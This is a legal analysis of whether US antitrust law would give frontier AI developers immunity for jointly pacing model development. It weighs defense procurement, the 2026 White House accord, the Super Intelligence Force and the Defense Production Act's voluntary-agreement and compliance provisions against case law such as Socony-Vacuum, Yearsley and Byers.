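The department can choose its suppliers, and under FASCSA it can also make its contractors remove a supplier's products from defense work. According to Mondaq, contractors have to do this only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. In April, after the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation, MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it in other contexts.

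Hegseth's February announcement would have gone further. It would have made a company that builds military aircraft, for example, stop using Claude in its payroll office. The government's lawyers conceded before Lin that no statute allowed this, and they did not defend it. The department therefore had no legal power to control Anthropic's dealings with other customers.

The known contract terms do not cover training plans. If a new Claude model fails the Pentagon's tests, the military won't use it, but Anthropic can still sell it to a bank the next day and start training its successor. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use finished models. The Pentagon does not appear to have asked Anthropic to train more slowly, delay a public release or agree on anything with OpenAI.

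A claim of implied immunity based on defense contracts very probably fails. On the first item of the checklist, procurement law mentions antitrust only to help enforce it. On the second, it gives the Defense Department power over what it buys and from whom, but not the power to approve a private agreement about what suppliers will offer other customers.

The other considerations do not support immunity either. The department has been extremely active, but its activity concerns the use, security and reliability of the products it buys. The contracts do not conflict with Section 1, because each developer can perform its own without consulting its rivals. Hiring four competing suppliers in July 2025 did not amount to asking them to stop competing, even if the awards may look like a joint program. Congress generally requires agencies to buy through full and open competition, so it probably did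 not mean to let suppliers restrict competition among themselves. A hospital or software company that waited longer for a better model because of such a restriction could not get compensation from the Pentagon.

A defendant's best reply is that the department's buying power amounts to regulation in practice. Anthropic gave Lin unrebutted evidence that reinstating the measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Few regulators can threaten a company with a loss of that size. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the threat more credible, since National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use FASCSA against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

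This control is real and might well change a company's behavior. But unlike the SEC in *Gordon*, the department has no statutory authority over the conduct in dispute. It can threaten to stop buying, as any large customer can, and it can also exclude risky suppliers, but neither power lets it decide whether suppliers may restrict output together. The department's pressure also ran counter to a pacing agreement, because it wanted fewer restrictions and announced its 2025 awards as a way to speed up its adoption of advanced AI.

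Suppliers that think a government customer is asking for something dangerous also can't assume they may refuse together. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal per se, even though many people thought the fees were too low and that defendants would benefit from an increase. The case was about price, so it would not automatically make an agreement among developers to reject contracts for autonomous weapons illegal. But it shows that antitrust law still applies when a joint refusal serves a good cause and the customer is a government, a problem Anthropic avoided by refusing alone.

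### Procurement rules on collusion

Federal procurement rules treat companies that sell to the government as competitors that must obey antitrust law. The main set of rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, includes a Certificate of Independent Price Determination, in which a bidder certifies that it did not consult or agree with competitors on its prices in order to restrict competition. The certificate also covers agreements about whether to bid and attempts to persuade another company to bid or stay out.

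A pacing agreement could make it hard for developers to sign this certificate. If three developers agreed not to offer any customer a model above a certain capability until the following year, and the department then asked for bids on such a model, they would already have agreed on whether to bid. They could say that their purpose was safety, not restricting competition, but they would be making that claim to the government in writing, and a false certification can lead to separate penalties.

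Procurement officials must also watch for collusion. By statute, an agency head who considers a bid or proposal to be evidence of an antitrust violation must refer it to the Attorney General. The government can also bar a company from future federal contracts for violating antitrust law in submitting offers. A defense official who learned of a pacing agreement during a purchase might therefore have a duty to report it. Such a duty would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the department's involvement makes the agreement lawful.

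The government has been rewriting the regulation since April 2025, when Executive Order 14275 called for a shorter text containing only what statutes require or what is essential to sound procurement. The rewrite cannot remove the duty to refer suspected violations to the Attorney General, because Congress imposed that duty. The certificate is required by regulation rather than by statute, but Section 1 prohibits collusion between bidders whether or not they have signed one.

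Some defense AI deals are outside the regulation. OpenAI's $200 million award, for example, was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that Congress lets the department use for prototypes. The regulation's certificate and most of its other clauses do not automatically apply to such agreements. That gives the department more freedom in how it buys, but it doesn't exempt the seller from the Sherman Act.

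The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Otter Tail*. Some of the restrictions that the utility relied on were in a contract with the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that supplied electricity. The Court held that this made no difference because, as the government's lawyers put it, contracting officers "do not have the power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act". Otter Tail had insisted on the restrictions, and the bureau regarded them as a hindrance. A frontier developer that persuaded the Pentagon to write a pacing clause into its contract would face the same objection, unless a statute let the department agree to it.

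### Doing what the contract requires

A contractor can still claim conduct-based immunity on the ground that it did what the government hired it to do. In the leading case, *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company built dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government, and the work washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because Congress had validly authorized the project and the company had done only what the government told it to do. The family could seek compensation from the government instead.

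A contractor relying on *Yearsley* therefore has to show that the government authorized the act, that the government had the legal power to do so, and that the contractor followed the government's instructions. A pacing agreement does not meet the first requirement if no contract calls for one. A clause requiring Anthropic to test a model before delivery would authorize the testing, and perhaps a delay in delivering that model to the military. It would not authorize Anthropic and Google to agree on when either would release models to the public.

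*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) established a narrower defense. After a Marine helicopter copilot drowned in a crash, his father sued the manufacturer under state law, claiming that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward and his son could not push it against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is protected from such a claim if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

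*Boyle* concerns conflicts between state law and federal contracts, so it does not obviously apply to a federal statute such as the Sherman Act. It might matter more in a suit under a state's own antitrust law, but even there, Justice Antonin Scalia's examples would not help developers. He wrote that if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, a state can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can satisfy both the contract and the state law. He also wrote that if an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. The department's commercial-first approach to AI is much closer to ordering by model number than to designing a helicopter. The department specifies what it wants the AI model to do and has no apparent interest in whether the seller coordinated its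 release schedule with a competitor.

In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Court held that government contractors have some protection from lawsuits, but not when they violate both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. The Navy had hired an advertising company to send recruiting text messages only to people who had agreed to receive them. Jose Gomez had not agreed, and he sued under a federal law on unwanted calls and messages. The Court rejected the company's argument that it shared the government's immunity because it was working for the Navy.

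Developers who made a pacing agreement would usually be acting without government instructions rather than violating them. That difference doesn't help them much, because *Yearsley* protects only what the government authorized. If a contract never mentions competitors, any decision to coordinate is the companies' own, and they remain responsible for it.

*GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026) makes the defense less valuable even when it applies. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Colorado under a federal contract. Detainees alleged that it made them clean the facility under threat of solitary confinement and paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO relied on *Yearsley*, but the trial judge found that its contract did not require these policies. The Supreme Court held that GEO could not appeal that ruling immediately, because *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defense to liability, not a right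 to avoid trial. A company that loses on this point before trial therefore normally has to wait for a final judgment to appeal.

This would be a serious drawback for a frontier developer. If a court wrongly rejected its *Yearsley* defense early in the case, the developer would have to hand over its internal emails and go through a trial, with triple damages at stake, before it could appeal that ruling.

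### What a protective contract would look like

The department could write a contract that required some coordination. Suppose it hired OpenAI and Google to build a classified cyber defense system together, and instructed them to exchange test results and to hold back the system until both had fixed a particular flaw. If the department had statutory authority for the project and the companies followed these instructions, they would have a good defense to a suit over the exchange or the delay. Customers would also have little basis for complaining that they had been denied the system, because it would be made only for the military.

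The defense would weaken as the companies' conduct went beyond what the contract covered. If they used the same meetings to postpone similar commercial models, they would be doing something the department had neither bought nor ordered. They might argue, and could well be right, that the commercial models had the same flaw, but the contract would still not have required the delay.

A harder case would be a contract that required several developers to pause commercial work as well. The requirement would cover the conduct, so the dispute would be over whether the department had the authority to impose it. The ordinary power to buy goods and services is a poor basis for controlling what a company sells to the rest of the country, as the government's concession about Hegseth's February announcement suggests, so the department would need some other statute. The DPA is the obvious candidate because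 it authorizes compulsory orders and contains its own protection from liability. But Hegseth only threatened to use it against Anthropic, and he wanted to get more AI for the military, not to restrict its supply.

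## Government encouragement, direction and the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of voluntary safety commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The companies also promised to meet regularly and set safety standards together. This comes closer to a federal request for cooperation between rivals than anything in the testing agreements, export rules or defense contracts, so a developer sued over a pacing agreement would probably cite it. But while courts have granted antitrust immunity to some companies that were doing what an agency required, they have refused it to companies that had only the government's approval or encouragement.

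### What the companies promised

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

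Most of the text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then commits to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and deployment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
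2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives the reports.

A company can do all of this without its competitors. The government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

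In the accord's joint commitment, the companies also promise to meet and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to pace AI development. None of the commitments limits how fast a company may train or release models.

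The accord has no enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which implies that the steps are not yet law. President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023.

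The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that broke its promise might still face a case if, for example, it advertised its outside audits and never hired an auditor. But the FTC would be enforcing the company's honesty toward its customers, which is different from supervising how the six companies coordinate.

On December 3 administration officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place by December 31. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. These dates make the accord more definite, but they are deadlines for setting up controls, so a company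 could meet all of them without slowing the training of its next model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the defense official whose memo justified excluding Anthropic from military work
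- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. David Sacks, who told the companies in September that they could slow down without anyone's permission, takes part from outside the government.

The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

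Some of its work does resemble regulation. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That week, Stan reports, the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not accept late warnings, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

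The Force has no statutory authority, however, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its charter reportedly proposes that the Force examine whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches, so the Force cannot impose that duty now. Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, has pointed to it and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk, but Congress gave both agencies the power to write binding rules. The Force has to rely on the powers of its members' agencies, and no statute lets any of those agencies approve agreements on the pace of AI development. A claim of implied immunity based on the Force therefore fails on the second question of the checklist.

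The Force's purpose is also a poor fit for antitrust immunity. According to the Associated Press's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump told the Force to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its report to him must cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation as well as the risks of AI.

### Why official approval did not protect the oil companies

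The leading case on government approval is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the early 1930s American oil companies were producing more than they could sell. Small refiners with little storage had to sell their surplus gasoline at almost any price, which pulled down prices on the spot market, where buyers pay for prompt delivery. This hurt the major oil companies because their prices to wholesalers were tied to the spot market. In 1935 the majors began a program in which each chose one or more small refiners and bought their surplus. They did not agree on an exact price, but taking the surplus off the market pushed prices up.

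The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write codes of fair competition and exempted companies that followed an approved code from antitrust law. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, administered the code for oil. In July 1934 he asked Charles Arnott, a Socony-Vacuum executive who chaired an industry committee, to help end price wars and stabilize prices. When the Justice Department prosecuted the oil companies over their buying program, they argued that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it.

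The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to two. Justice Douglas accepted for the sake of argument that officials had "known of those programs and winked at them or tacitly approved them". He wrote that this did not give the companies immunity, because Congress had laid down a procedure for obtaining it and they had not used it. If informal approval were enough, "virtual volunteers" would be setting national policy in place of Congress and the officials it had chosen. He also considered it irrelevant that the program might have served the aims of the 1933 Act. Douglas added that even proper approval would have lapsed when the Act expired in June 1935, and the companies had kept buying into 1936.

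Frontier developers would have a weaker claim than the oil companies. Ickes had asked for stable prices, which is roughly what the buying program was meant to produce, but the accord does not ask anyone to slow down. The oil companies could also point to a statute under which officials might have exempted them, while the accord does not rest on any such statute. The DPA gives companies a separate procedure for getting antitrust protection for voluntary agreements, and a court could reason, as Douglas did, that signing a document at the White House does not replace the procedure Congress provided.

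An official assurance can help a defendant in a criminal case. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company charged with polluting a river should have been allowed to show that federal regulations had misled it about what was illegal. A developer might raise a similar defense if the Justice Department had told it that a joint pause was lawful and then prosecuted it for taking part. The accord contains no such assurance. Even if it did, customers could still sue for triple damages, because the government's assurance would not bind them.

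### An order from the agency: name.space

Conduct-based immunity applies when the government tells a company what to do. The Second Circuit considered this immunity in *name.space v. Network Solutions* (2000). Network Solutions maintained the internet's root file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .org, under an agreement with the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. In 1997 a small company called name.space asked Network Solutions to add more than 500 new domains, and sued for monopolization after it refused.

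That June, the Foundation instructed Network Solutions not to add new domains while the government worked out its policy. In October 1998, after the Commerce Department took over the agreement, an amendment required Network Solutions to get written direction from the government before making or rejecting any change to the root file.

The trial judge ruled that Network Solutions was immune because it was an instrument of the federal government. The Second Circuit agreed on immunity but thought this reasoning too broad, since it might protect a government contractor whatever it did. The court looked instead at the particular act, and found immunity because the refusal was "compelled by the explicit terms" of the company's agreement with a government agency and by the government's policy for running the domain-name system.

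To use this case, a developer would need a government instruction that covers the act its customers complain about. A document showing close work with the government would not be enough. The developer would also have to explain why the case should apply to different conduct. Network Solutions was one company managing one file for the government, while a pacing agreement would restrict what several competitors do in their own businesses. An agency could usually get the delay it wanted by giving each competitor a separate order.

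### A limit negotiated with the IRS: Byers

*Byers v. Intuit* (2010) is probably the most useful precedent for AI companies because it involved competitors that had negotiated the limit on their conduct with the government. In 1998 Congress set the IRS a goal of having 80% of tax returns filed electronically by 2007 and told it to cooperate with the private sector by encouraging competition. In 2002 the IRS made an agreement with the Free File Alliance, a consortium of tax-software companies. The companies would let at least 60% of taxpayers prepare and file returns online for free, and the IRS promised not to offer competing software. A new agreement in 2005 limited the free service to the 70% of taxpayers with the lowest incomes.

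Stacie Byers, who had paid to file electronically, sued Intuit, H&R Block and others, alleging that they had conspired to restrict free filing. To an antitrust lawyer, this was a serious accusation because competitors had agreed on how many people could get a product for free.

The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Byers's suit. Like the Second Circuit, it looked at the conduct, and it found the companies immune because their agreement with the IRS required the cap on the free service that Byers was challenging. They were immune even though they had an obvious interest in the cap and Congress had told the IRS to encourage competition.

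A developer could argue from *Byers* that rivals may accept a restriction together if a federal agency negotiates it with them to serve a public purpose. That is a fair reading as far as it goes. But the tax companies' immunity depended on several things that the accord lacks:

- **A written restriction.** The 2005 agreement contained the 70% limit. The accord contains no limit on training or release.
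- **An agency with a statutory task.** Congress had told the IRS to promote electronic filing and to work with private companies on it. Congress has not given the White House a program for slowing AI.
- **Obligations.** The tax companies had to keep to the limit while they took part in the program. The accord is voluntary throughout.

The 70% limit also applied only to a government program, and the companies could still set their own prices outside it. A pacing agreement would limit the developers' whole output.

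Some courts might not accept conduct-based immunity in this form. The Supreme Court has not endorsed it, and the two appeals courts that have endorsed it sit in New York and Philadelphia. Their decisions do not bind federal judges in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. A judge there might give more weight to *Otter Tail*, in which the Supreme Court held that contracting officers cannot grant immunity from the Sherman Act. The decisions can be reconciled if immunity depends on who wanted the restriction, because the federal agency in *Otter Tail* regarded it as a hindrance. That distinction would make it harder for a developer to claim immunity if it wrote a pacing clause itself and persuaded an official to sign.

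### Where the accord falls

The cases form a rough scale, from conduct that officials tolerate to conduct that they require:

| What the government did | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Officials knew of a private program and tacitly approved it | *Socony-Vacuum* | No immunity |
| A federally funded body gave advice, and a company acted on it | *National Gerimedical* | No immunity |
| An agency negotiated an agreement that contained the restriction | *Byers* | Immunity for the restriction |
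| An agency ordered a company not to act | *name.space* | Immunity for the refusal |

The accord's place on this scale depends on which conduct the plaintiffs challenge. The four layers of control fall between encouraged and negotiated, because the companies and the President signed the same text and later agreed on dates, but no company has to comply. Few customers would sue over the audits anyway. The meetings about standards are encouraged. A pacing agreement is at most tolerated, and even that is doubtful, since Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI development.

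Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, suggest that the accord's clause on regular meetings might work as the antitrust waiver that Amodei had asked for. The clause may have some practical effect, because the Justice Department would look foolish prosecuting companies for holding meetings that the President had endorsed. But the accord does not bind the states or private plaintiffs, and companies might use a lawful meeting to make an unlawful agreement. If five developers in the working group on standards agreed to delay their next models until spring, the clause would explain why they had met but would do little to defend the agreement.

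The accord could even hurt the developers in an antitrust case. Plaintiffs have to prove that competitors coordinated, and regular meetings give them an opportunity to do so. That opportunity alone doesn't prove an agreement, but if several companies postponed their models soon after a meeting, a judge would be more likely to find an agreement plausible, as Judge Rowland did when containerboard makers raised their prices shortly after public announcements.

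The Force's leaders warned the companies about reporting and correcting failures, which each company can do alone. That weakens any claim by a developer that it had no real choice but to join a pacing agreement, even though the leaders used the language of command and Ferguson's agency can investigate the companies. If the President ordered the developers to jointly stop training, he would need a legal basis for the order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. If developers asked a court to excuse a pacing agreement because the President had demanded it, the court would probably begin with the same objection.

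However, developers may jointly ask the government for such a law. Antitrust law generally does not punish competitors for petitioning officials, even when the law they want would reduce competition. Developers could jointly tell the Force that Congress should cap training runs, but this protection would not cover an agreement among themselves to adopt the cap while Congress considered it.

### What the antitrust enforcers have said

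The two federal enforcers responded to the request for a waiver in September, before the companies signed the accord. Ferguson told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies might use both to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. An article on Mondaq about AI safety coordination quotes him as saying that anyone at a frontier developer who wanted to discuss a concern "would get a meeting". He too suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety.

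Their predecessors mostly agree. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, so the companies don't need an exemption for it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous and unvetted products.

Woodward's department was also considering guidance on AI safety. He mentioned a 2014 joint policy statement in which the department and the FTC explained that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as malware signatures, without antitrust trouble. The statement would be a good model for exchanging jailbreaks or warnings about dangerous model behavior. As Mondaq's article notes, the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which are much closer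 to ordinary competition.

The guidance does not seem to have appeared by early December. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) names Woodward as one of its two leaders. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its jobs include coordinating AI cases and developing guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and evaluating compliance measures. This guidance is only planned, and it would mainly concern the misuse of AI. In February the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into what should replace their old guidelines on competitor collaborations, and that inquiry could also produce something useful.

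In the meantime, a developer can ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter. The developer describes a planned collaboration, and the Division replies whether it currently intends to sue. The department can change its position later, but it has a long-standing practice of not bringing criminal charges against a company that disclosed everything. A group of developers could request a letter for a narrow plan to share test results. They would be unlikely to get a favorable one for a joint cap on training, given what Ferguson and Woodward have said.

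The FTC has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts describes it as an examination of possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, in which the agency is expected to compel documents and testimony from executives. This is consumer-protection work, so it does not amount to supervision of agreements between developers. The FTC also enforces antitrust law, and it could open a second case if it found evidence of a pacing agreement in the documents.

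### How much weight a court would give the enforcers

The enforcers' statements are relevant to implied immunity because a court has to decide whether a regulatory scheme conflicts with antitrust law. Ferguson enforces antitrust law and is also a vice chair of the Force. He would be well placed to notice if applying Section 1 to AI developers were frustrating the administration's AI policy, but he has warned against an exemption. Woodward leads both the Antitrust Division and the Justice Department's AI task force. Neither man has reported a conflict between antitrust law and the administration's AI policy.

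This evidence helps plaintiffs, but its weight is limited. Antitrust enforcers seldom like exemptions from the law they enforce, and the Justice Department opposed immunity in both *Gordon* and *NASD* and lost. In *Credit Suisse*, the government's lawyers proposed a compromise in which the lower courts would try to separate the banks' forbidden conduct from what securities law permitted, but the Supreme Court granted immunity instead.

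In those cases, though, the SEC had detailed powers over the conduct. AI developers have no comparable regulator to point to.

An official's remark at a conference is weak evidence of what the law means, and published guidance is better. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which the Supreme Court cited with approval in *Loper Bright*, the weight of an agency's view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. Judges often consult the enforcers' merger guidelines on this basis but aren't bound by them. The Justice Department can also file a statement of interest in a private lawsuit. It could do so in the consumers' case against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google to explain how it thinks Section 1 applies to safety cooperation.

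Agency guidance can interpret an antitrust exemption that Congress has written, as the FTC did in its January 2025 statement on the exemption for workers who organize, but it cannot create one. If the Justice Department announced that some monitored pauses were lawful under the rule of reason, developers would find it harder to claim implied immunity, because the announcement would suggest that antitrust law can accommodate safety and that a court has no conflict to resolve.

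## Antitrust protections that Congress has written or been asked for

Antitrust enforcers cannot create an exemption, but Congress can, and it has protected several kinds of cooperation that resemble what frontier developers want. An assessor should check whether any of these statutes covers the agreement, because the company would then not need implied immunity. If none does, the statutes are evidence against implied immunity, because a Congress that wrote careful exemptions for some joint conduct probably did not mean to exempt other conduct by saying nothing.

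### How a DPA voluntary agreement works

Section 708 of the DPA lets competitors cooperate for national defense under government supervision. The government has to start the process, which runs as follows:

1. The President finds that conditions exist which, in the words of the U.S. Code, "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The President can then delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official, who acts as the agreement's sponsor.
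2. The sponsor gets the Attorney General's permission to consult the companies. The Attorney General consults the FTC before giving it.
3. The sponsor and the companies develop the agreement at meetings with both antitrust enforcers. The sponsor announces each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript. The public can attend and read the transcript, with exceptions for matters such as classified information.
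4. The sponsor approves the agreement and certifies in writing that it is necessary. Under the rules of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in the Code of Federal Regulations, FEMA's administrator must also approve the certification and send it to the Attorney General.
5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds in writing that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of any agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose. The agreement takes effect only after the Attorney General publishes this finding.
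6. Both enforcers monitor what the companies do. The agreement expires after five years, and the sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end it sooner.

The companies also write plans of action, which set out how they will carry out the agreement and need their own approval.

A participant that follows the process gets a defense to civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws, which is much better protection than a favorable letter from the Justice Department. It has to prove that it complied with the rules and that its conduct fell within an approved agreement or plan, or was part of developing one. The defense fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

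Congress deliberately made the process demanding to minimize these agreements' anticompetitive effects. A memo in the Ford Library describes the 1970s bill that added the direct-threat finding and involved the Attorney General and the FTC in "all aspects of program policy and review".

### Whether section 708 could cover a pacing agreement

Section 708 will stay in force even if Congress lets most of the DPA expire, because the Act's expiry date does not apply to sections 707 and 708, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The rest of the Act is currently set to expire on December 11, 2026, under a stopgap law whose draft text appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

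The government has also been using section 708. In August 2025 the Energy Department issued its own rules for voluntary agreements, which are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025). In April 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) approved an agreement among companies that supply nuclear fuel and said it would monitor them with the FTC and the Energy Department. In June President Trump authorized the defense secretary to set up agreements among munitions makers, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge, as saying the agreements would let suppliers "work together, essentially collude".

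No known section 708 agreement covers frontier AI, so developers cannot use the defense today. It is less clear whether the government could approve a pacing agreement. The heading of section 708 in U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950, as Amended* refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply", and the nuclear fuel and munitions agreements are meant to increase supply, while a pacing agreement would reduce it. But the operative text requires only that an agreement help provide for the national defense, which the DPA defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. If a new model could break into power grids, an agreement to hold back similar models until utilities had fixed their security flaws would arguably qualify.

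The Attorney General's finding would be harder to get. Someone would have to explain why each developer could not delay its own model, or why the government could not deal with the danger by other means. A developer could answer that separate delays would not last because a company that waits alone loses customers to rivals that don't. This argument is reasonable, but this administration is unlikely to accept it, since its officials have said that companies can slow down by themselves and that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation. Section 708 could therefore protect a pacing agreement, but companies cannot use it without the President's support.

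### The shield for obeying a DPA order

Under section 707, people who obey a rule, regulation or order under the DPA are not liable for damages or penalties for anything that results directly or indirectly from obeying, even if a court later decides that the order was invalid. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange had settled with veterans and wanted the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court refused because section 707 offers "immunity, not indemnity", so it does not require the government to reimburse a company whose defense fails.

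Section 707 of the Defense Production Act would protect a developer only if it had an order to obey. Title I of the Act lets the President require companies to put government contracts first. He can also control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, but only after finding that it is scarce, that national defense depends on it, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without causing real hardship. If he ordered a cloud company to reserve its chips for the military, and this delayed a developer's training run, section 707 would protect the cloud company from the developer's claim for damages. Title I probably would not authorize an order to stop training a model because it is dangerous, though a company that obeyed one could still invoke section 707.

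Section 708(a) of the Defense Production Act provides that nothing in the Act gives immunity or a defense under the antitrust laws, except the defense for voluntary agreements. Read literally, that means section 707 is no defense to an antitrust claim. A developer could reply that section 707 protects "any act" done in compliance with an order, but section 708(a) is more specific about antitrust and Congress added it later, so it probably controls.

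That matters less than it may seem, because a company that pauses on the President's order has not agreed with its rivals to pause. It could defend itself on that ground, or claim conduct-based immunity if the order required joint action. The case is harder if developers receive separate orders and then agree to delay longer than the orders require. Section 707 would help them little, even without section 708(a), because the extra delay would be their own decision.

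The government has not used section 707 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to protect companies that pause AI development. The reporting duty President Biden imposed did not restrict training, and Hegseth only threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic.

Section 707 is permanent, but the power to issue new orders under Title I expires unless Congress renews it. That power lapsed for several weeks in the fall of 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes. If Congress misses the December deadline, section 707 will remain law, but the President will have no Title I authority to issue an order that it could protect.

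### Cyber threats, joint research and exports

Three other statutes protect cooperation between competitors. They differ in how much protection they give:

| Statute | What it covers | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) | Private companies sharing information about cyber threats and defenses, or helping each other with them | Removes it |
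| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) | Joint research and some joint production and, since 2004, the work of standards bodies | Guarantees the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the venture notifies the enforcers |
| Export Trading Company Act of 1982 | Export activities listed in a certificate from Commerce | Removes most of it, but people harmed by conduct that breaks the statute's standards can still get an injunction and actual damages |

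Of these protections, CISA 2015 is the closest to AI safety work. Under it, a developer could send a rival the technical signature of an attack on both companies' networks. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the law already covers certain safety research. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reads it more narrowly, as covering traditional cybersecurity but not the risks that models themselves create. The narrower reading is safer for a company to rely on because a model that helps someone design a pathogen, for instance, does not threaten a computer network.

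CISA 2015 does not protect a pacing agreement. It covers information and assistance, and it expressly does not permit competitors to exchange information about future competitive planning. The date of a company's next model is a clear example of such information.

CISA 2015 is also close to expiring, with its current extension ending on December 11, 2026. Congress let it lapse during the fall 2025 shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's annual defense bill would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but by early November the Senate had not begun debating its version. A company that wants to rely on CISA 2015 should check that it was in force on the day the companies shared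 the information.

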